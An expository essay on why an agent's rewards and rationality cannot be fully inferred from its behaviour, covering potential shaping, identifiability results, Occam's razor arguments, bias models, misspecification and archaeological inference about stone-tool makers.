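One ambiguity survives even then. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied a way of changing a reward function without changing the best behaviour, which they called potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward from a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, and after discounting the two amounts are equal.

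Suppose a commuter walks along a river from home to the station and then takes a train to the office, where the trip ends. The office has a potential of zero. Under the shaped rewards, her discounted total is

[r(walk) + γΦ(station) − Φ(home)] + γ × [r(train) + γΦ(office) − Φ(station)]

The two terms in Φ(station) cancel and Φ(office) is zero, which leaves

r(walk) + γ × r(train) − Φ(home)

She could also take a bus straight to the office, for a shaped total of r(bus) − Φ(home). Shaping lowers both totals by Φ(home), so the difference between them stays the same. On a longer route, every potential except the first cancels in the same way. In general, shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by that state's potential, and the Boltzmann rule depends only on differences in Q. Kang proves that the soft Bellman equation preserves this result.

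The two reward functions can still describe very different people. The table uses γ = 0.9 and potentials of −5 for the station and 0 for home and the office.

| Description of the commuter | Walk | Train | Bus | Total for walk and train | Chance of walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enjoys the river, puts up with the train | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 | 89% |
| loves trains, puts up with the river | −2.5 | 4 | −1 | 1.1 | 89% |

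The two commuters behave identically no matter how many mornings the observer watches. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simpler case, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

### The identifiability theorem

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models like Rust's. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for maximum entropy agents. If rewards depend on the state and the action, two reward functions r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

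r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = γ × expected value of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for every state and action

Cao and colleagues also show how to construct every reward function that fits the behaviour. The observer picks any value V(s) for each state and puts these values into the anchor method's equation for R(s, a). Without an anchor to fix the values, every choice of V explains the behaviour perfectly. For example, a world with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves 100 free numbers, one V(s) for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to continuous worlds, where rewards can also vary freely in situations the agent has no chance of encountering.

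The ambiguity grows if rewards can depend on how an action turns out. Suppose the bus is late on half of all mornings. The commuter may have a reward of −2 when it is late and 0 when it is on time, or −1 either way. Both average −1, and only the average affects her choice when she boards, so her choices do not show whether she minds being late.

The range of rewards that fit the agent's behaviour shrinks if rewards depend only on the state. Kang states the condition under which the observer can then recover the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. For every potential (a function that assigns a number to each state) that is not the same everywhere, there must be some state in which two of the agent's actions lead to different average potentials.

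The condition can fail, for example, with day and night. A farmer can choose which field to work in, but night follows day whatever he does. A potential that depends only on the time of day therefore has the same average after each of his actions. The observer can raise the reward for daytime and lower it for night-time by suitable amounts without changing what the farmer does, so nobody could tell from his behaviour whether he prefers day or night.

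Adversarial IRL, a neural network method by Justin Fu and colleagues, is designed to learn the reward and the potential separately. It trains a classifier, whose score is a state reward plus a shaping term, to distinguish the expert's actions from those of a learned policy. Kang shows that when the training succeeds completely, the score equals log P(a | s), which the observer could have estimated directly. Separating the reward from the potential then requires that the reward depend only on the state, that actions have deterministic outcomes, and that the world be suitably connected and explored well enough by the expert.

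### When the setting changes

The remaining reward functions all predict the same behaviour in the setting where the agent was observed, so the ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the agent there. But they can predict different behaviour in a new setting. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people change their decision rules when governments change policy.

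Suppose the bus company shortens its route so that the bus ends at the station and passengers have to take the train from there. The commuter who enjoys the river has even less reason to take the bus, and her chance of walking rises from 89 to 95 percent. The commuter who loves trains can now reach the train without the walk she dislikes, so her chance of walking falls to 18 percent. An observer with unlimited data from before the change could not predict which of these would happen.

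Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment if the potential is attached to the state the agent actually reaches, so a potential of that kind is not at fault. The error arises because the observer never saw a bus arrive at the station, and the reward inferred for the bus was correct only for a bus that goes to the office. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on the next state. If an action's effects change, then for any average reward one chooses, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average reward in the new setting. The old behaviour therefore no longer guarantees good predictions for any action whose effects have changed.

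The two reward functions still give the same predictions after some changes. If the bus keeps its old route but a higher fare lowers the reward for taking it by exactly 1, both predict that the commuter will walk 96 percent of the time. They agree because subtracting the same known amount from both leaves them differing by the same potential, and actions have the same effects as before.

### Watching in more than one setting

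We can also use the shortened bus route to tell the two commuters apart. If the station has potential φ, the rewards are 2 + 0.9φ for the walk, −1 − φ for the train and −1 for the bus. On the old route φ cancels, but on the new one walking is better than the bus by 3 + 0.9φ. If the commuter walks on 95 percent of mornings, the difference must be 3 and φ must be zero, so she is the one who puts up with the train for the sake of the river.

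Cao and colleagues prove that two settings are enough to recover the reward function up to a constant if their transitions or discount rates differ sufficiently. The differences must rule out any potential that varies between states and fits both settings. The commuter example does not quite meet this condition, because a potential for home would add the same amount to the walk and the bus. She never returns home during the trip, so the potential would affect nothing else. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the reward up to a constant from two experts. Both results assume that the reward function is the same in the two settings.

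With real data, the settings also have to differ enough. Suppose the bus keeps its old route, but the observer watches the commuter when she is less patient. With a discount rate of 0.5, walking is better than the bus by 2.5 + 0.4φ. With a discount rate of 0.89, barely different from the original 0.9, it is better by 2.11 + 0.01φ. An error of 0.05 in the estimated difference would shift φ by about 0.13 in the first case and by 5 in the second, which is enough to mistake one commuter for the other.

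Observing an agent that faces a deadline can take the place of observing it in a second setting. On the last step before the deadline, the only future the agent has to consider is a final reward, while its earlier choices also depend on later steps. Cao and colleagues show that the resulting changes in behaviour over time can determine the reward up to a constant if the observer knows the final reward and the other rewards stay the same over time. When each action has only one possible outcome, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and has time to reach every state.

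If rewards can change over time, the ambiguity returns at every step. Shehab and colleagues look for the explanation in which the reward function changes as seldom as possible, and their algorithm is guaranteed to find it. But the observer has to know already whether the agent's wants are that steady.

### Choosing the setting

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts, instead of waiting for them to change. According to Cao and colleagues, this approach can recover state rewards up to an added constant and a scale factor if the environments are suitable. The scale stays unknown because the agent makes no random mistakes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks and aims to predict what the agent would want in new ones.

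Choosing carefully which settings to watch an expert in can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider cases such as a robotics laboratory, where changing the weight of an object is easy but every demonstration takes a skilled operator. Their algorithm first tries each available setting to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the setting in which a demonstration should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. A setting is informative about some part of the reward if changing that part would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there.

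The algorithm searches for a reward function that leads to good behaviour in all the available settings. Villin and colleagues prove that the largest shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of how many settings there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The guarantee assumes that the observer knows the relevant features and the value of β. If the expert doesn't choose in the way the method assumes, the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the best performance.

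Other agents can also be part of the setting. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers rangers who want to anticipate where poachers will go. Suppose the rangers guard one area on half of all days. One poacher expects a reward of 6 there on unguarded days and −2 on guarded days, which averages 2. Another expects 2 either way, perhaps because he is good at hiding. The two respond identically to this patrol, but only the first would stay away if the rangers guarded the area every day.

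Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, rangers who only watch how poachers respond to one fixed patrol cannot be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal new one, however long they watch. In their method, the rangers vary their patrols to learn how the poachers respond. The loss from planning with the inferred reward then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of interactions.

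### Keeping every reward function that fits

Often the observer has only one record from one setting and cannot get another. They can still use the feasible set, which contains every reward function that explains the behaviour. Suppose the observer is sure that the commuter's rewards all lie between −5 and 5. The potential φ can then be anywhere from −6 to 4, and her chance of walking after the bus route changes could be anywhere from 8 to 99.9 percent. The feasible set gives no useful forecast of her response to the route change, but every reward function in it gives the same forecast for the higher fare.

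Someone who has to act must still choose what to do when several reward functions fit the observed behaviour. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) divide existing methods into three groups. Some pick any feasible reward function and rely on it being right. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which can be too cautious and is usually hard to compute. The third group minimises the average loss, which Lazzati and Metelli prefer as a compromise.

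Averaging reward functions requires weighting them. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward function within fixed limits makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has watched the agent. They propose weights that favour none of the policies an expert might show, and derive a formula for the resulting average reward function. As in Bayesian IRL, planning with the average is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but the average need not resemble the agent's own reward function.

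### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

So far the observer has known how the agent believes the world works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) reverse the problem for AI systems. Their observer sees how much utility each decision produces but does not know the agent's model of the world. They assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to some internal causal model, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watched it. How the system works inside does not matter, as long as such a model describes its behaviour.

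The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40 percent of patients had a certain level of blood pressure. Among these patients, all of those given treatment 1 did well, compared with half of those given treatment 0. Doctors want to use the system for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose for them.

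The 40 percent contribute 0.2 to the average advantage of treatment 1, since treatment 1 helps all of them and treatment 0 helps half. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would respond to the treatments with their blood pressure at the new level. The AI might believe that treatment 1 would help all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse, so this group could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The advantage of treatment 1 in the AI's model therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment.

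In this simple case, with z for the new blood pressure level, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

P₁(good outcome and z) > P₀(good outcome and z) + P₀(not z)

Here P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under each treatment. The condition requires treatment 1 to come out ahead even if it fails every patient whose response is unknown and treatment 0 helps them all. If 90 percent of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.55, so the AI would certainly choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that their general version of this condition is exact, in that whenever it does not hold for a decision, some internal model fits all the observations and favours that decision. Observing the agent in several environments where it is grounded can narrow the range.

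The table gives the limits that Bellot and colleagues calculate for the advantage of treatment 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. Weaker assumptions widen the range between these limits.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The AI predicts the effects of its decisions correctly | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Its predictions may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which is at least 90% likely to be good when the observed one is | −0.64 | 0.82 |
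| It pursues its own measure, with no known relation to the observed one | −1 | 1 |

The last row contains no information about the AI's choice. The same happens if the AI learns that its environment has changed and the observer does not know what effect the AI expects the change to have.

An observer can learn even less about whether the AI believes it treats people fairly. One test of fairness is whether a person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is compatible both with the AI believing it passes this test and with the AI believing it fails badly. They can set somewhat tighter limits on how much harm the AI believes its decisions cause, because those limits depend on how often each decision turned out well.

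These predictions also rely on the AI always choosing what it believes is best. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption by considering an agent that reliably avoids a decision only when another is better by more than a certain margin. The observer can then rule out fewer decisions and has to know the margin.

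## What if the observer does not know how rational the maker was?

Omar takes his umbrella on rainy mornings when he has time, but leaves it at home when he is in a hurry. Most people would say that he wants to stay dry and forgets the umbrella when he is rushed. This explanation makes one claim about what he wants and another about how well he pursues it, and his behaviour is evidence only for the two claims together. The methods described so far mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming a rule for how the agent chooses, such as the Boltzmann rule.

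Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer has to infer both. They use the word "planner" for any procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward function into a policy. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

p(R) = π

The observer has to find p and R. Mindermann and Armstrong make this as easy as they can by letting the observer know how the environment works and exactly what the agent would do in every situation (π).

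### Five explanations of Omar

On a rainy morning Omar can either take the umbrella or leave it. He takes it when he has time and leaves it when he is in a hurry. All five pairs in the table produce this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | Description of Omar |
|---|---|---|
| picks the higher reward, but the lower one in a hurry | 1 for taking, −1 for leaving | wants the umbrella, forgets it when rushed |
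| picks the lower reward, but the higher one in a hurry | −1 for taking, 1 for leaving | wants to leave it, and manages this only when rushed |
| always picks the higher reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for the alternative | perfectly rational, wants the umbrella only when he has time |
| always picks the lower reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for the alternative | perfectly perverse, dislikes everything he does |
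| ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule | 0 for everything | wants nothing |

The top row gives the common-sense explanation. The row below it reverses both the planner and the reward function, and the two reversals cancel out. Mindermann and Armstrong call the other three pairs degenerate because, in each, either the planner or the reward function is trivial or a copy of the policy.

They also prove that any reward function can explain any policy. The short proof pairs the reward function with a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

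Suppose Omar has one of three reward functions: he wants the umbrella, wants to be without it, or doesn't care. He can take two actions in each of two situations, so he has four possible policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so there are 4³ = 64 planners. Whichever policy Omar follows, each reward function explains it when paired with exactly 16 of the planners. An observer who starts by treating all 64 planners as equally likely therefore learns nothing from his behaviour about what he wants.

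### Why more observation does not help

Someone who maximises a reward function and someone who minimises its negative behave identically in every setting. Whatever the observer sees is equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them never change. Watching the agent in a second setting therefore doesn't help, although it can often separate the reward functions that fit the same behaviour because of potential shaping. Asking Omar does not settle it either, because speaking is also an action, and a perverse Omar who wanted to hide his forgetfulness would tell everyone that he forgot.

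*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares this with physics. Suppose someone claims that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour relativity over the angels, but physicists can use either theory because both make the same predictions. The explanations of Omar's behaviour also make the same predictions, but a friend who wants to help him has to choose between them. The friend should hand him the umbrella if he wants it and hide it if he doesn't.

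A reader's comment on the post gives a more worrying example. People who try heroin tend to keep taking it, so a machine might infer that everyone wants heroin and that not trying it is a mistake.

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that if a helper knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. With rewards of 1 and −1, for example, the loss is 2 if the helper gives Omar the umbrella when he doesn't want it or hides it when he does. Tossing a coin makes the average loss 1 in either case, and no other rule has a smaller worst case.

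### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because the program would have to contain nearly the whole record. An observer can turn this measure into a prior by halving an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its shortest program.

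The argument compares the length of each explanation with the length of the policy, written K(π):

- Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy. Any pair that explains the policy therefore contains all the information in it, and cannot be much shorter than K(π).
- A degenerate pair needs only the policy and a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does". Its length is therefore close to K(π), which makes it one of the simplest explanations available.
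- Reversing the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible explanation and its reverse have similar lengths.

A sensible explanation probably needs more than this, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits, the instruction for a degenerate pair takes 20, and the judgements about mistakes take 100. Under the prior, the degenerate pair is then 2⁸⁰ (about a trillion trillion) times as probable as the sensible one.

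Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, but they give reasons to believe it. For example, experiments have shown that the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the exact strength of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. An explanation that settles such questions contains information about whoever is judging the choices, as well as about the person who made them.

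### Does the measure of simplicity matter?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that in a language designed for the purpose, the sensible explanation of a person could be the single symbol 0. Switching between two languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Their result applies to "reasonable" languages, in which the short instructions really are short, and there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

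If reversing a sensible explanation added even ten bits, the prior would favour the original by about 1,000 to 1. In a language where "pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest", there may be no difference at all. A referee for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, complained that the argument in an earlier draft relied on a constant with no upper limit. The referee later accepted the explanation of why sensible pairs are complex, but still thought the result about ignorant helpers added little to Everitt's.

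An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* tests some other measures. One also counts running time, which seems to penalise the perfectly rational Omar, since his planner has to run the policy again for each action it compares. But a slightly longer program can detect that the reward function is a copy of the policy and run the policy just once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because each is trivial in at least one degenerate pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an explanation could get round this by using one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

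These results make it unlikely that an observer can find the right explanation using a general rule about simplicity. The observer could choose a language in which human-like explanations are short, but would first have to know what those explanations look like.

### Normative assumptions

People can still judge what others want, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. David Hume argued similarly that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

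Even a weak assumption about a maker's rationality can let an observer infer the maker's goal. Suppose an observer has no idea whether Omar wants an umbrella, but is 99 percent sure that he does what he wants nine times out of ten. The observer gives the other 1 percent to the possibility that he does the opposite of what he wants nine times out of ten. If Omar takes the umbrella on nine mornings out of ten, the observer should be 99 percent sure that he wants it, and should still be 99 percent sure after a thousand mornings at that rate. The data show that he has a strong tendency to take the umbrella, but only the assumption supports the conclusion that he wants it.

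To check whether people usually do what they want, psychologists would already have to know what some people want.

### Evidence from inside the agent

An observer who can look inside the agent has more evidence than behaviour alone. In another appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

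The two explanations predict the same call but involve different calculations. One program estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 percent. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 percent. Anyone who could read the program could tell which Alice was playing, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A human brain has no such labels, so the observer would have to work out what each part represents.

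Internal evidence can therefore rule out some explanations. If the agent is visibly weighing up rewards, for example, its planner does not ignore them. But the evidence may not show whether a number represents something good or bad. Many programs pick the option with the lowest score. An engineer who found one would assume that lower scores were better, and would hardly consider that the program might be designed to pick the worst option.

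### The principle of charity

Philosophers call this kind of assumption the principle of charity. Donald Davidson's 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation" concerns an interpreter who has to learn a stranger's language from scratch. If the stranger makes the same remark whenever it rains, the remark may mean "it is raining", or it may mean "it is dry" and the stranger is always wrong about the weather. Davidson's solution is to assume that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He thought the interpreter has to assume this, because if an interpreter cannot find such beliefs in a creature, there is no reason to think that it has beliefs at all. On this view, a perfectly perverse Omar is not a serious alternative to the ordinary one.

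In David Lewis's 1974 essay of the same title, the interpreter starts with more evidence. He knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in Karl's brain, and has to infer Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meaning of his words. Two of Lewis's principles bear directly on Omar. The rationalisation principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's principle of charity requires them to be roughly what someone with Karl's history ought to believe and desire, which leaves room for understandable mistakes.

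The rationalisation principle counts against interpretations in which Omar does the opposite of what he wants or wants nothing. On its own, it favours the interpretation in which he is perfectly rational and wants an umbrella only when he has time. The principle of charity counts against that interpretation, because people normally still want to stay dry when they are late. The interpreter therefore has to decide how strange a desire must be before a mistake becomes the better explanation, and neither principle gives an exact answer.

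Lewis believed that if the known principles ever allowed two very different perfect solutions, some principles must still be missing. Mindermann and Armstrong similarly conclude that behaviour and simplicity are not enough. But charity has a drawback, since it makes the interpreter's own standards part of the inference. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

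### Manners and commitments

The economist Amartya Sen argued that choices can be a poor guide to preferences even when nobody makes a mistake. In "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), he describes a guest who likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. She takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. Under the test for consistent shoppers, her choices seem contradictory.

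The options can also change what someone believes. In Sen's example, a person would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay away if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The person likes tea as much as before but has learned something about the host.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen added the idea of commitment: people sometimes choose something because they think it is right, even though they expect it to leave them worse off. An observer who treats every choice as evidence of what benefits the chooser will misread such choices.

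An MDP can represent the polite guest if the state includes the number of apples and the reward function includes a penalty for taking the last one. This makes her choices consistent, but the observer still has to decide what the penalty means. She may not want the last apple, in which case her manners belong in the reward function, or she may want it and be following a rule, in which case they belong in the planner. A host deciding whether to insist that she take the apple needs to know which is right.

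### Building in known biases

Psychologists have documented many of the ways people go wrong, and an observer can build some of them into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In a simple formula, a reward d steps away is worth 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the person's impatience.

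Suppose k is 1, and a walker values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. She starts 5 steps from the café and 3 from a doughnut shop on the way. At that distance the café is worth 10/6, or 1.7, and the doughnut is worth 6/4, or 1.5, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6, while the café, 2 steps further on, is worth only 3.3, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call such a walker naive, because she did not foresee that she would be tempted. A sophisticated walker would foresee it and might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

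The observer model uses Bayes' rule to weigh every combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of walker. In one test, a walker bought doughnuts in two episodes and took the longer route to the café in a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the longer route as noise.

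Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54 percent thought that she preferred the café. This near-even split is weak evidence that people favour the café, but it suggests that they do more than count visits. In another experiment, 120 people saw a walker who had already shown that she liked the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people, who were given no such background, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. The model also ranked these explanations highly.

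The walker was invented, so the experiments can show how closely the model matches people's judgements, but not whether either was right. The method also depends on choosing the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, works through the night at the end and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated how long the work would take. An observer who allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing all night.

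### Learning biases from behaviour

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias by training a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. A reversed planner could also be the same in every task, so they added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the reward function for some of the tasks and can learn the planner from those. The second is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In that case, they first train the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjust the planner and the rewards together.

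They tested both versions on 12 simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some discounted hyperbolically. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The table gives the reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| What the observer assumes | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator |
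|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator is optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Planner learned, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Planner learned, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Planner learned, no further assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Demonstrator is optimal, exact planner instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues consider this gain small compared with the accuracy lost by using a network, since an exact planner scored 98.1 percent on the optimal demonstrator. Their comparison holds for most demonstrators who made no random errors, but with random errors, the exact planner often failed badly and averaged well below both learned versions.

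The row with no further assumption illustrates Mindermann and Armstrong's argument. The rewards this version inferred were almost useless, but its planner and reward function together predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the version that started near optimal. In new grid worlds with the walls moved, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 percent for the other version.

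A known bias can sometimes make a person's wants easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan and colleagues, gives an example in which a dangerous hole leads a rational agent to move away whichever of two rewards is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal its preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference to an observer, provided the observer knows that the person is an optimist.

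### How much damage does a wrong model do?

A good fit to the data does not show that the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that if this model is wrong, the inferred reward function may be wrong too, even when the fit is perfect.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in an observer's model still let the observer infer a good enough reward function, given unlimited data. They use two standards for "good enough". The weaker requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

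If the observer assumes that the agent is optimal, no error in that assumption is tolerable by either standard. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is safer. The inferred reward function then has the right best policies as long as, in every situation, the agent sometimes takes each action and takes the best ones most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if the observer's sole error is in the value of β.

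These conditions allow for random mistakes but not for many systematic ones. When Omar is in a hurry, he usually leaves the umbrella behind although he would be better off with it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that he prefers to be without it on those mornings, and will become more certain of this after watching him for longer.

Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly all such models fail even the weaker standard if the observer has the wrong discount rate or transition function. Suppose a saver can take 5 now or wait five steps for 9. With a discount rate of 0.9, the later reward is worth 5.3 now, so a Boltzmann-rational saver with β = 1 waits 58 percent of the time. An observer who knows the value of the immediate reward but believes the discount rate is 0.99 will infer that the later reward is about 5.6. At the saver's real discount rate, 5.6 in five steps is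 worth 3.3 now, so an adviser using the inferred rewards would tell the saver not to wait.

Both standards are strict, since a reward function fails if it gets even one best policy slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how large the errors are. It ignores differences that do not affect how a reward function ranks policies, such as potential shaping and scale. Its measure of distance runs from 0 for reward functions that rank all policies identically to 1 for exact opposites. The paper concludes that a very slight error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward function.

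Under their definition, a model fails if it produces a large error for even one reward function the agent might have. Knowing more about what the agent might want can rule out some of these cases. For example, if the agent gets a reward for only one kind of move, the wrong discount rate no longer matters for finding its best policy. Experiments also suggest that improving the model is worthwhile. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues confirmed that wrong models can produce large errors, but found that the errors can shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

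## How do archaeologists tell whether and why an object was made?

Archaeologists can rarely test a theory of how a maker chose, because nobody recorded the choices. With the oldest objects, it may be unclear whether anybody meant to make them. Untrained people reason well about crumbs and open drawers because they already know what people do with biscuits and drawers. Someone who digs up a three-million-year-old broken stone may not even know which species broke it. Archaeologists therefore spend much of their time finding out which actions leave which traces.

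Most of the early evidence is stone, because stone lasts. Hurwitz, Almeida-Warren and colleagues (2026) note in *Impacted Bones* that no plant-based tools are known from before about 430,000 years ago, although stone tools may go back more than three million years. To make a sharp edge, a knapper uses a hammerstone to strike a flake off a piece of stone called the core. The flake has a platform where the blow landed and often a bulge just below it. Its outer face may have scars where earlier flakes came away, or patches of cortex, the weathered surface of the original stone. Flakes covered in cortex probably came off the core earlier than flakes covered in scars.

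### Working back to the actions

From features like these, archaeologists reconstruct the *chaîne opératoire* (French for "operational sequence"), the series of steps from choosing the raw material to making, using and discarding the object. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Slippery and Billy*, a 2004 paper by Hiscock, archaeologists have often gone further and taken repeated shapes and extensive working as signs that the knapper (the person shaping the stone) had a design in mind and followed it step by step. But a sequence of steps does not show that anyone planned it.

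Refitting gives the most direct evidence of the sequence in which flakes came off a stone. The archaeologist fits broken pieces back together, and if the inner face of one flake fits the outer face of another, the first came off before the second. Arroyo, Hirata and colleagues (2016), in *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees*, gave chimpanzees in Japan stones from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, where archaeologists have found many early stone tools. The chimpanzees cracked 639 macadamia nuts with 4,919 blows. One hammer lost 39 fragments, two of which fitted together in this way. Three of the 39 looked like a knapper's flakes, although the chimpanzee was only trying to open nuts. Refitting can therefore show the order in which pieces came off without showing that anyone wanted them.

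Use-wear analysis looks at the damage an object suffered in use. Haslam, Gumert and colleagues (2013), in *Use-Wear Patterns on Wild Macaque Stone Tools Reveal Their Behavioural History*, tested it on 60 stones that wild macaques in Thailand had used as hammers. The monkeys strike oysters with the pointed end of a small stone, as if with an axe, and pound loose snails, crabs and nuts with the face of a larger one. One researcher watched the monkeys and collected the stones. Another, who did not know how the monkeys had used each stone, scored the damage on ten zones of its surface. The researchers then combined the most informative scores with the stone's weight:

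score = 1.21 + 1.07 × crushing on the point − 1.22 × crushing on the face − 0.014 × weight in grams

A positive overall score indicates an axe, and a negative score indicates a pounder. For example, a 100-gram stone with a crushing score of 4 on its point and 1 on its face has an overall score of 2.9. Swapping the two crushing scores changes the overall score to −4.0.

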